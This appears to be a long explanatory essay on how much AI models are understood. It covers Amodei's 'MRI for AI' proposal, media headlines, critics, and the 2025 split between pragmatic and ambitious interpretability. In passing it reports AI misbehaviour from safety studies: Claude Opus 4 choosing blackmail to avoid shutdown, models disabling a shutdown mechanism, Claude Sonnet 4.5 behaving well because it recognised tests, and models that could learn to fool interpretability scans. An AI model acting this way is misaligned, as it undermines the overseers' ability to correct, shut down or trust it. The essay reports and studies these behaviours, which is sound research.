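Amodei also describes several problems unrelated to the risk of models scheming. Companies find jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse, only by trying them, but might block them systematically if they could see what knowledge a model contains. The law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, so they cannot leave those decisions to a model that nobody can explain. Biologists can use models to predict patterns in DNA and proteins, but often learn little about why the patterns occur. If it ever became plausible that models have welfare, their statements about it would not settle the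 matter, because training might have taught them to pretend to be fine.

His remedy is an "MRI for AI", a scan that would find a wide range of faults in a finished model. Developers would treat the faults with further training and then scan again. A footnote adds that developers should not train a model directly on the results of the scan. A model trained that way might learn to produce clean scans while keeping the fault, and the scan would no longer be an independent check. Consulting the scan too often during one training run would have the same effect, but more slowly.

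Anthropic had tried a small version of this. One team planted a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei does not say whether those teams would have failed without the tools.

Amodei's argument for urgency rests on his dates. He thought that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable MRI for AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. On those dates, the MRI would arrive three to nine years after the systems it was most needed for. The gap might be smaller, because 2026 and 2027 were his earliest dates for such systems and he did not say they were the most likely.

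Most of Amodei's proposals are meant to speed up interpretability research. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on it, and scientists from other fields to take it up. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He thought it was too early to make these tests compulsory, since nobody could yet say what the law should require.

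He also wanted to use export controls on advanced chips to gain time for interpretability. The controls might give democratic countries a lead of one or two years over China, and they could spend part of it on this research. Even two full years would not close the smallest gap between the dates he gave. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, told VentureBeat that the strongest supporters of export controls also expect them to gain no more than a year or two.

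Amodei called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be "totally ignorant" of how such powerful systems work. Democracies could use part of their lead in AI to put interpretability on a firmer footing before they went on to truly powerful AI, but that would mean waiting. He doubted that even companies in democratic countries would slow down without truly compelling evidence of danger. He regards the progress of AI as unstoppable, and he compared fighting the market over it to stopping a freight train with a toe. That AI progress can't be stopped is the most disputable premise in the essay, and Amodei supports it with little more than his experience and the economic value of AI. The case for interpretability does not depend on this premise, because if companies could slow down, the research would be just as useful and would have more time to succeed.

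### Thirty million features out of a billion

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that there might be "a billion or more concepts in even a small model". He called the share found "only a small fraction" and gave no percentage, but his figures imply one:

30 million / 1 billion = 3%

The 3% is a maximum because Amodei wrote a billion "or more", and the true share is probably lower for two other reasons. His 30 million seems to refer to the largest dictionary in the 2024 study, which had room for 34 million features, but only about 12 million of them ever activated. Twelve million is 1.2% of a billion. The billion was also his guess for a small model, and Sonnet was medium-sized. If Sonnet had three billion features, 12 million would be 0.4% of them.

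The share could also be much higher. Amodei did not explain how he arrived at a billion, and nobody knows how many features any large model has. If models represent most of what they know by combining general features, as Templeton and colleagues thought possible, Sonnet might have only 100 million features, and Anthropic would have found 12% of them. The same experiment can therefore yield an estimate of 0.4% or 12%, depending on the assumed total.

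Amodei had used a similar figure before. In a post that seems to date from 2024, the AI blog The Algorithmic Bridge quoted him as saying "Maybe we . . . understand 3% of how [neural nets] work". The blog shortened the quotation and gave no context, so it is unclear whether he meant a share of features. The share of features found would overstate how much anyone understands, because a feature's label seldom explains what the model does with it.

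Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found "only a small number" of circuits by hand and expected a model to contain millions. Any realistic figures would put the share found far below 3%. As a hypothetical example, 100 circuits out of one million would be 0.01%.

Anthropic was trying to automate the search for circuits. A trained person took about two hours on a typical graph. At two hours per circuit, a million circuits would take one person roughly 1,000 years of work. This estimate is rough because one graph can contain several circuits and one circuit can appear in many graphs.

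### "No idea" and "on the verge"

Amodei wrote that "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level," why a model summarising a financial document chooses some words over others. Later in the essay, he wrote that he felt the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way", though he called the task ahead Herculean.

Both statements can be true, since one describes what researchers could explain in April 2025 and the other describes how fast their methods were improving. But Amodei overstated each elsewhere in the essay. "Totally ignorant" is too strong, since he had just described 30 million features and the path from Dallas to Austin. He also overstated the progress when he wrote that a year earlier "we couldn't trace the thoughts of a neural network" and that "today we can". His own researchers had just reported that tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a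 quarter of the prompts they tried, most of them short.

Amodei's two forecasts also differ in kind. Detecting most model problems by 2027 was Anthropic's goal, and a company may set a goal it does not expect to reach. Amodei himself expected the MRI within 5 to 10 years, and expected it to work on "even very advanced AI". Both forecasts will be hard to score. In 2027 researchers could plant faults in a model and count how many a scan finds, but that would not show how well it detects faults that nobody planted.

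### What the headlines kept

In March, Fortune had published *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* (Kahn, 2025), which described the circuit-tracing results as a fundamental breakthrough. In May, Futurism covered Amodei's essay under the headline "Anthropic CEO Admits We Have No Idea How AI Works". The two headlines could give conflicting impressions of how much Anthropic understood, though both articles drew on the same research.

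Futurism quoted Amodei's sentence in full further down in its article, including the words "at a specific or precise level". VentureBeat replaced those words with an ellipsis, leaving "we have no idea… why it chooses certain words over others". Windows Central's headline, *Anthropic's CEO says "we do not understand how our own AI creations work"*, was accurate, because Amodei had written that without a qualifier. The full headline of ITdaily's *Brain Scan for AI* was too optimistic. It described Amodei as aiming "to Understand AI Models by 2027", which is much more than his goal of detecting most of their problems.

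VentureBeat also told its business readers that Anthropic was the leading laboratory for "interpretable" AI, which it defined as models that let people understand, to some degree, what they are thinking. Anthropic did lead in interpretability research, but the models it sold were as opaque as anyone else's, and that opacity was the reason for the essay.

Axios made the most alarming use of the essay in its *Behind the Curtain* column of 9 June 2025, subtitled "The scariest AI reality". The column opened with the accurate statement that the companies building language models "don't know exactly why or how they work". A few lines later it dropped the word "exactly" and said that the companies don't know why their machines do what they do. Its last line said that "no one knows why" chatbots invent facts and threaten people.

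The columnists quoted Amodei's essay, Sam Altman's remark in Geneva and a statement from Anthropic. They also asked ChatGPT to explain the problem and had someone at OpenAI confirm the answer. They reported fairly that engineers know what data a model learns from, and that companies think people can trust a technology without fully understanding it. But they used "not exactly" and "not at all" as if they meant the same thing, and did not explain the difference.

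A week later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) linked the admission to human extinction. It said that the makers of AI "don't know with precision how it actually works", yet Amodei puts the chance that it destroys humanity at 10–25% and Elon Musk at up to 20%. It asked whether readers would board a plane at those odds. A few paragraphs later, it went further and called the workings of the models "a mystery" to the companies.

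Amodei's essay claimed only that the opacity of AI models makes their risks hard to predict and hard to rule out. No one can derive a probability of harm from that opacity alone, and the odds that Axios quoted are personal judgements. Other people, who know just as little about what happens inside the models, find the arguments for such dangers laughable, as Amodei acknowledged.

Readers who hear "not precisely" can infer that researchers know something and could learn more, but those who hear "not at all" can't make sense of the Dallas experiment, or of a law that requires companies to disclose how they use interpretability. Anyone who knows how training works can also show that the stronger version is false, and may then seem to have refuted the accurate version too.

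Specialists sometimes write the same way. The title of *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is as absolute as Futurism's headline. But according to the post itself, researchers understand architectures and training and have some hard-won insights into the learned algorithms, though they don't have anything like a full understanding. One commenter still thought that people systematically overstate the point.

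### The case that the admissions exaggerate

Eryk Salvaggio, a fellow at the website Tech Policy Press, answered both Amodei and Axios on 17 June in *The Black Box Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025). He accepts that Amodei's admission accurately described what Anthropic's researchers were studying, but objects to people using "black box" outside that context to suggest that a machine has hidden motives. In his view, the unknown part is how the model links words through an enormous number of weights, which he calls a matter of "statistics, not ethics".

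Salvaggio's example is a safety test that Axios had also used. Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 that it was an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The prompt left the model two options, blackmail the engineer or accept the shutdown, and 84% of its answers described blackmail. Salvaggio argues that the model continued the story the testers had set up.

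He is right that the set-up matters, and Axios did not mention that the model had only two options. But "it followed statistical patterns" would have explained any other percentage just as well. Accepting the shutdown was also a plausible ending, and nobody could say from the statistics of language alone why the model so often chose the other ending. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this mistake the "Re-description Fallacy". Calling a model's work next-word prediction or matrix multiplication redescribes the behaviour without identifying the internal mechanism that caused it.

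Salvaggio makes a better point about secrecy. Companies know what data they trained on, how they selected it, and what hidden instructions they give a chatbot before each conversation. They could publish this information now. When outsiders cannot tell why a chatbot treats some people worse than others, part of the reason may be that the company has decided not to tell them. Calling the models black boxes makes such decisions look like scientific limits. Amodei's transparency proposal would do little about this, because it covers safety and security practices and does not mention training data.

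Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), of Radboud University in the Netherlands, put the objection most strongly. *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* calls the claim that nobody knows how these networks work "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". The researchers write that people know the structure of the networks "because we designed and built them", and also know what the networks are for and what mathematical function they should approximate. They add that experts understand pendulums and databases, even though nobody can fully predict or control those either. They argue that "understanding" has no technical meaning in the public admissions, and that people use the word to sell AI by making it mysterious.

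Guest and colleagues also argue that each artificial neuron does nearly the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard statistical method that nobody calls a black box. They ask why people who understand one neuron would not understand thousands.

A very small network suggests an answer. Suppose that a unit multiplies two inputs, each either 0 or 1, by the weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and switches on if the total is greater than a threshold t. No choice of weights lets this unit detect that exactly one of the inputs is on:

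- To respond to either input alone, it needs w₁ > t and w₂ > t, so w₁ + w₂ > 2t.
- To stay off when both inputs are 0, it needs t ≥ 0, so 2t ≥ t.
- To stay off when both inputs are 1, it needs w₁ + w₂ ≤ t, which contradicts the other two.

Three units can detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. The first detects that at least one input is on, the second detects that both are on, and the third responds when the first is active and the second is not. If someone changes the weights, the same three units compute something else. A person can understand a single unit completely and still not know what a group of them does.

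Anyone can work out the answer of a three-unit network from its weights in a few minutes, but nobody can do this with billions of weights, even though the larger network is no different in principle. Guest and colleagues are therefore right that there is nothing mystical here, but "we designed and built them" is true only of the architecture and the training. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It argues that because training, not a person, finds the solution, researchers typically do not know how their model performs a given task and have to study it much as they would study nature.

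The double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, is also a poor comparison. Nobody can predict its motion for long, but a physics student can write down the equations and explain that prediction fails because tiny differences at the start grow quickly. A language model is almost the reverse, because anyone can find out how it responds to a prompt by running it, but nobody has a short account of how it arrived at the response.

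Guest and colleagues do accept that people don't know one thing, which is what data a network has stored in compressed form. This narrows the disagreement but doesn't end it. One program might store a table of every sum up to 99 + 99, while another adds digit by digit and carries. They would give the same answer to every question in the table, but only the second could add 347 and 256. Whether a network has stored something like the table or something like the procedure therefore affects what it will do with questions nobody has tested.

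### Gao's statement and the levels of understanding

In 2024, before the essay appeared, Leo Gao defended the claim that "we don't understand how neural networks work" as "quite accurate", as quoted in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* His wording suggests that he was answering people who thought it inaccurate. The Algorithmic Bridge quoted only the claim itself, which turned a considered judgement into a flat statement, and reported that Neel Nanda "strongly seconded" it.

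Gao knew better than most people what researchers had achieved, because that same year he was the first author of the study that extracted 16 million features from GPT-4. OpenAI began its summary of the study by acknowledging that researchers could not yet make sense of the activity inside language models.

He and Guest and colleagues can both be right because they are talking about different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the task a system performs, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry the procedure out. When Haiku does addition, everyone knows the task, and engineers knew that the model would carry it out by multiplying and adding numbers on a chip. Researchers still had to discover the procedure, in which some paths in the model estimate the size of the answer while others work out its last digit. It is the procedure that would help someone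 guess which sums the model might get wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument using the example of a car differential. They add that even someone who understands everything about weights, activations and training will be perplexed when an AI does something its developers did not intend.

The dispute is partly about what a word means, and Guest and colleagues have good reason to complain that people seldom say which sense they mean. Which sense is useful depends on the purpose. Building a network requires understanding the architecture and the training, but deciding whether to trust a finished model with a new kind of task requires knowing its procedures, and Gao's sentence was accurate about those. Nanda, who had seconded it, also told Wiblin in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast that neural networks are "only kind of a black box", which is a reasonable description of a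 system whose procedures researchers have partly uncovered.

Amodei exaggerated when he called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Bayer sold aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Until then, chemists knew every atom in the molecule, much as developers can read every weight in a model, and doctors judged the drug by its effects. AI may well be more worrying because it is more general and changes faster, but that doesn't make the lack of understanding unprecedented.

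### Who gains from the mystery

Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject. Fortune (2026) described another long essay he published on the dangers of AI, in January 2026, as partly "a novella-length marketing message", though it did not think he was insincere. Much of Anthropic's safety work also makes its models more reliable and easier to control, which businesses want. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he said openly that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain "a unique advantage" in industries that need explanations for decisions.

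This suggests a slightly different motive from the one Guest and colleagues and Salvaggio describe. Anthropic has more to gain from seeming closest to solving the mystery than from the mystery itself. The mystery could drive customers away, since Amodei was telling banks they could not use models like his for mortgage decisions. Salvaggio concedes something similar when he writes that, without awe, a lack of control just makes a technology "a shoddy system".

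Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that interpretability had no commercial value for roughly the first four years Anthropic worked on it, and that the company published all of this work for others to use. He is not a neutral source on this, but competitors could and did read the papers.

Commercial interest also doesn't reliably predict what a company will say. Andreessen Horowitz had money in AI too, and it told governments that the black box problem was solved. People outside the companies have made much the same admission as Amodei, including Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, who told Quanta Magazine in April 2025 that the field was nonetheless "well ahead of where we were five years ago". Wattenberg is not fully independent, because Amodei thanks him for comments on a draft of the essay, but he was not selling a model.

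Kapoor objects on different grounds from the other critics. He does not dispute that the models are opaque, but he thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from it. He warns against a "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that nobody can responsibly use or regulate a system without fully understanding how it works inside. In his view, interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. Some of the most effective protections, such as filters that check a model's answers before users see them, do not require anyone to look inside the model. He also argues that a model has only as much power as people give it through its connections to the outside world.

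This argument is convincing for many uses. A filter can stop instructions for making a weapon without anyone knowing how the model came to write them. But any check on a model's output catches only what a person or program can recognise as harmful, so it would not help much against the case that worries Amodei most, a model that deceives people with answers that look entirely acceptable.

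## 2025: researchers divide over whether full understanding is possible

During 2025, several leading interpretability researchers came to share part of Kapoor's doubt that safety requires a full understanding of AI models. They had mostly discussed how much of a model they understood, but now they also argued about how much they would ever understand and how much they needed to.

### What the field agreed was missing

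In January 2025, more than two dozen researchers from many groups could still write a joint statement, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They included Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, and Stephen Casper, a critic of Anthropic. Sharkey and colleagues wrote that researchers needed better methods, had to work out how to apply them to particular goals, and faced social and political questions about the research and its effects.

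The paper divides reverse-engineering into three steps: splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the description. A mistake in the first step undermines the other two, because even a good description of the wrong part is of little use. Sparse autoencoders were the usual tool for splitting a network, and the paper discusses their faults at length.

The statement is a synthesis and may not reflect every contributor's view. It was also easier to sign because its definition of understanding included practical success as well as prediction, so people who hoped to explain whole models and people who only wanted tools that worked could both agree to it. These two groups had begun to separate by the time Sharkey and colleagues published the paper in a journal in September.

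### DeepMind tests sparse autoencoders on a practical task

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check the autoencoders' output against, so the team tested them on a task that was useful in its own right. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. They reasoned that if autoencoders were ever to serve ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible.

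The task was to recognise when a user wants something harmful, even if a jailbreak disguises the request. The researchers also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as one that quotes a dangerous request and asks only for its word count. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

Both kinds of detector read the activations at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model from Google. The simpler kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum:

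score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe uses every activation, and nobody has to know what any of them means. The other kind, a sparse probe, computes a similar sum from a few of the autoencoder's features.

The team expected the sparse probe to work better on new jailbreaks. A detector with thousands of inputs can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, while one that uses a few meaningful features, such as danger or violence, should be less likely to.

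The linear probe instead outperformed the autoencoder features. The researchers measured the probability that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both its training prompts and similar prompts, and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training prompts. About 20 features together fit them and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

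In another experiment, the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activations instead of the originals. Performance fell by only about 0.002 on prompts similar to the training set, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. If the larger drop is from 0.999 to about 0.95, the probe goes from misordering one pair of prompts in a thousand to about one in twenty. The unexplained remainder therefore contained information about harm, which the probe needed mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

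The autoencoder probably improved the linear probe too, because it helped the team find and correct a flaw in the data. While preparing the data, the team noticed that a feature for question marks separated harmful prompts from harmless ones very well. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for them. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could expose such flaws about as well, and that, across many datasets, sparse probes rarely beat ordinary ones. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the second is not fully independent confirmation.

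DeepMind's team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. They kept the method as a tool and said others should still work on it, but suspected that the field had invested too much in it. They would not have made this decision on the harmful-intent result alone. Other groups had also reported disappointing results when they used autoencoders to steer models or make them forget things.

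Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the experiment showed, arguing that even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten the linear probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether a detector generalises better when it relies on a few sensible concepts, not whether autoencoders find the right ones. Another reader in the same discussion suggested that the model might use a concept slightly different from what the people who labelled the data meant by "harmful intent". An autoencoder that found the model's own concept would then perform worse than a probe trained on the human labels, even though it would be a better guide to how the model works.

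Smith and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, and their data cannot rule it out. The data support their practical conclusion better than any explanation of why the autoencoders performed worse. A company that wants to catch harmful requests can use the cheap detector, which worked almost perfectly.

Marks also pointed out that a linear probe used only as a classifier hardly counts as interpretability, because nobody examines the direction it has found. The probe can flag a harmful request without anyone knowing how Gemma represents harm or uses that information. Researchers could therefore detect a much larger share of problems without being able to explain any more of the mechanisms.

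### Why Nanda stopped expecting guarantees

Nanda had once been much more ambitious. He told 80,000 Hours that an early project had inspired him to think researchers might understand everything important in a model. He had taken a small network that did addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2, and worked out from its weights that it used trigonometry, an elegant method he had not expected.

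By May 2025 Nanda had changed his mind about what such work could deliver. His post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published in a personal capacity, begins with an argument he used to accept. The argument is that a clever, deceptive AI can say whatever its testers want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes, so people can be confident that it is honest only by looking inside. Amodei's essay had made a version of this argument, though Nanda later added a note admitting that he had first read it as a stronger claim than Amodei made.

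Nanda thinks the argument applies a double standard by dismissing tests of behaviour because they can miss deception, when interpretability can miss it too. A mechanism for deceiving people would be evidence of danger, but researchers could overlook it. In a passage quoted in the discussion of Nanda's post, the writer asks whether understanding 90% of a model would be enough, or whether it would take 99% or even 99.99%. If researchers could explain 99.9% of the mechanisms in a hypothetical model with a million of them, 1,000 would remain unexplained, and a habit of deceiving people might need only a handful.

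One reader answered that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception it contained. The explanation would replace the model, so researchers wouldn't have to prove that the discarded part was harmless.

But replacing GPT-4's activations with a copy at a single point had hurt its performance as much as losing 90% of its training compute would. Another reader estimated that existing explanations covered at most about 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain. A further objection was that many small rules, each harmless and well understood, might combine into something nobody foresaw.

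Nanda loosely suggested that "high reliability" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He did not expect any current approach to achieve that for an AI far more intelligent than people. He was less sure about the distant future, because many AI researchers working on the problem might make breakthroughs he could not predict. He still considered interpretability valuable and worth the investment, and he wanted to combine it with other imperfect checks likely to fail in different ways.

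In a September interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda explained why he thought full understanding had not "panned out". When someone asks a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model looks up the fact, but other things also influence its answer. The word "Jordan" alone makes basketball a little more likely, basketball is a common sport, and the model must answer in English. Nanda compared a full account of these influences to knowing that he was speaking 1% faster because he had slept half an hour less than usual. Most of these details are irrelevant to safety, but anyone who claims to understand the model fully has to include them.

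He also thought that interpretability researchers could easily fool themselves. In one well-known experiment, researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave directions to the tower that included a train to Rome, as if the new fact had replaced the old one. These observations were correct, but they fitted more than one explanation. Later work suggested that the change had added a very strong new signal, which drowned out the old fact without removing it. When a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the altered model could answer "Rome".

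### 90% of the concepts, 90% of the time

Wiblin, who conducted the interview, set a much lower target than full understanding in his introduction. He wrote that people should be able to muddle through if researchers could detect 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and combined interpretability with other methods. Nobody had measured either figure, and doing so would require a list of the concepts a model uses. Nanda expected researchers never to get more than "noisy partial approximations" to such a list.

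The target still makes sense as a way of separating detection from explanation. If a tool recognises 90% of concepts and notices each of those 90% of the time, it catches about 81% of all the occasions on which the model uses a concept. Suppose that a deceptive answer involves eight concepts, that the tool has an independent 81% chance of catching each, and that any one of them would be enough to raise suspicion:

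- The chance of catching all eight, as a full explanation would require, is 0.81⁸, or about 19%.
- The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.19⁸, or more than 99.99%.

The second result is far too optimistic for real use, because the misses would not be independent. Autoencoders tend to miss rare features, and a form of deception that researchers had never seen might involve several such features. Many of the concepts would also be harmless by themselves. Wiblin said in the interview that deception might be in the 10% or even the 1% that researchers did not understand. Coverage of 90% could therefore be very useful for catching problems but still be far from enough to guarantee that there are none.

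### DeepMind turns to "pragmatic" interpretability

Around the start of December 2025, Nanda's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering and would concentrate on problems that seemed important for the safety of future AI. Researchers would test their progress on tasks with measurable results and try simple methods before complicated ones.

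The team's main example came from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But Claude had also become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress this awareness:

1. They recorded the model's activations for two contrasting prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user.
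2. They subtracted one set of activations from the other, which gave a direction that roughly stood for "this is a test".
3. They subtracted that direction from the model's activations while they ran the alignment tests again.

The rate rose to about 8%. This is good evidence that the 0% could not be trusted, but the 8% is less certain. The method only reduced the model's awareness of being tested, which would make the figure too low, but changing the activations may also have had side effects, which could make it too high. DeepMind's team says that distinguishing a loss of awareness from side effects is a core difficulty.

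In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that the field's efforts towards near-complete understanding had been no use for this problem. Sparse autoencoders had not beaten the simple subtraction. He still thought they were "pretty great" for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but they did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

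Researchers could sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Palisade Research had asked models to solve a series of easy maths problems and told them partway through that they would soon be shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism, which looked like an attempt to preserve themselves. Rajamanoharan read the reasoning that one model wrote before acting, which suggested it was trying to finish the task. Such reasoning can be misleading, so he tested this explanation by changing the instructions. When he told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the maths, it stopped resisting.

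The team also had technical reasons to doubt that full understanding was achievable. Autoencoders still made large errors, with no sign that these would go away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment gives a false picture of what the disabled part does. And models increasingly work in many steps and use other software, so an explanation of one answer covers less of what they do.

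DeepMind's work on autoencoders also bears on the percentages. In the first half of 2024, its team tried to make autoencoders copy activations more accurately, and Nanda said he learned little from it. The error went down, but nobody knew how small it had to be or what a smaller error would allow them to do.

DeepMind's team did not rule out that reverse-engineering could succeed, and called it "one bet among several". The team also left room for research driven by curiosity, provided that researchers checked after a limited time, aiming for two weeks, whether it had led to something testable. One critic replied that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify in advance, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before inventing them. That would be a fair objection to demanding a practical result from every project,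 but here it is strongest against the short time limit.

### Gao's case for ambition

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he described as his personal opinion. He compared the pragmatic approach to looking for a bug in a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals a little, and the overall picture may be wrong. A debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the program as it runs, can show at once that several assumptions were mistaken.

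Gao also argued that a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning on future models. If researchers know why it works, they have a better chance of predicting when it will fail. DeepMind's team also wanted methods that would work on future models, but it hoped to find them by testing methods on the best models available.

His main evidence that progress was possible was OpenAI's research on sparse circuits, published in November 2025. The researchers trained new models from scratch rather than trying to untangle an existing one. Their training method forces circuits to be sparse, so that only a few parts of the model are involved in any one behaviour.

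Gao compared the results with a well-known 2022 study of how a small language model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". The circuit in that study contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the layers of neurons. OpenAI's new circuits accounted for behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, about 250 times fewer. Gao said that a person could often fully understand such a circuit in a day.

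OpenAI's test of the circuits was also slightly stricter than the 2022 study's. To test whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, researchers replace the activity of everything outside it with an average and check whether the behaviour remains. The 2022 study took its averages from prompts for the same task, so those averages can still carry information about the task, such as the fact that the sentence contains two names. OpenAI took its averages from the full range of training text, which removes more of this information.

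Gao acknowledged that the comparison has limits. The 2022 study explained a model that already existed, while OpenAI built models to be easier to explain. He guessed that the techniques could be extended to existing models, but accepted that building models this way could not scale to frontier models. Neurons and connections picked at random were also much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. He mentioned an interpretable version of GPT-1, a 2018 model, as the next goal. He hoped it would reveal recurring patterns that would help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2, and so on.

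Gao also gave one of the lowest published scores for current understanding. He wrote that the strongest measures researchers could devise give "a score of precisely zero" for every existing technique, so the field has to use weaker ones. He found this encouraging because it left plenty of room for measurable progress. Although Gao was optimistic and Nanda pessimistic, they had much the same view of how little is understood now.

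### Could a person hold the explanation?

A critic of Gao's post asked what "full understanding" would mean. If it means one person could answer any question about a model, the critic thought it impossible, because the model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Giving the person a long time to look things up would only partly help, because an unexamined part of the model could still make the answer wrong. If the aim is only to give better answers than today's methods do, the critic found it hard to see how it differs from the pragmatic approach.

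AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* makes a related argument based on size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Producing that explanation would mean compressing a terabyte by a factor of a billion. If this were possible, the article argues, the model itself could probably have been far smaller.

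This is a good argument against an explanation that is both short and complete, but explanations can also be long and well organised. No single engineer knows every detail of an airliner, but engineers can still find out why a part failed. The repeated patterns that Olah described in 2021 would help, though perhaps not enough. They made one circuit about 50 times simpler, but a terabyte divided by 50 is still 20 gigabytes.

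Another reader defended Gao by pointing to a limit of the pragmatic approach. If developers use a detector to choose which models to keep, they will tend to keep ones it cannot catch, including some that hide the problem. Amodei warned against training models on the results of a scan because of the same danger. Someone who understood the cause of the problem could correct it directly. The argument is a strong reason to keep some researchers working on the ambitious goal, which most of Gao's critics in the discussion also wanted.

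### From "one-thousandth" to 2028

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were far more pessimistic. They doubted that interpretability would catch up at its current pace, because each generation of models is much more complex than the last.

In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that current understanding of AIs is less than a thousandth of what Deep Blue's engineers knew about their program, and between 0.02% and 2% of what safety requires. If it is 2%, the field would need about 50 times its current understanding for safety, but more than 1,000 times to match Deep Blue's engineers. Safety would then require less than 5% of the engineers' level, assuming both guesses are right and understanding can be measured on a single scale. So even Yudkowsky and Soares leave open the possibility that partial understanding would be enough. They add that reading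 an AI's thoughts would not by itself enable anyone to change them as they wished.

Eric Ho, the chief executive of the interpretability company Goodfire, made the most optimistic forecast. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 podcast interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, the host asked whether and when people would confidently understand a neural network. Ho replied that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out" and invited listeners to hold him to it. He added that success might require a new idea of what a network's basic units are, so his forecast did not assume that listing features would be enough.

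Ho has a commercial interest, since Goodfire's business depends on interpretability succeeding. He called himself "very biased", and the host joked that 2028 would be just in time for his next funding round. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire, but Anthropic's own goal for 2027 was only to detect most model problems. Lee Sharkey, the first author of *Open Problems*, had joined Goodfire, so the company was in a good position to know what was still missing.

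One of Ho's reasons for optimism is weak. He said researchers could already explain some percentage of a network by reconstructing it, and could work to raise that number. DeepMind's team had spent months raising the same kind of number but learned little about what it was good for. Ho also said the field had "mostly" resolved superposition, which DeepMind's team still counted among the main obstacles.

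Ho's better argument was that AI can be used to study AI. Language models already label features automatically, and as they improve, their labels should improve too. Goodfire had applied its methods to DeepSeek's R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Nanda had also said that large numbers of AI researchers might overturn his forecast. But more labels would not solve the problem if autoencoders divide the model into the wrong parts.

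Ho was more careful in writing. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives no date for full understanding and says that "success is not guaranteed". In it, he wrote that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can be explained, even in the limit. He guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time. He thought a larger effort could achieve much more, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who had once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on the field, agreed.

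## 2026: what is said as models grow more capable

In 2026, Anthropic published two methods for turning a language model's activations into words anyone can read. Both came with figures that could be mistaken for estimates of how well models are understood. The same year, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that newer models were getting harder to check.

### Amodei and Olah on their own models

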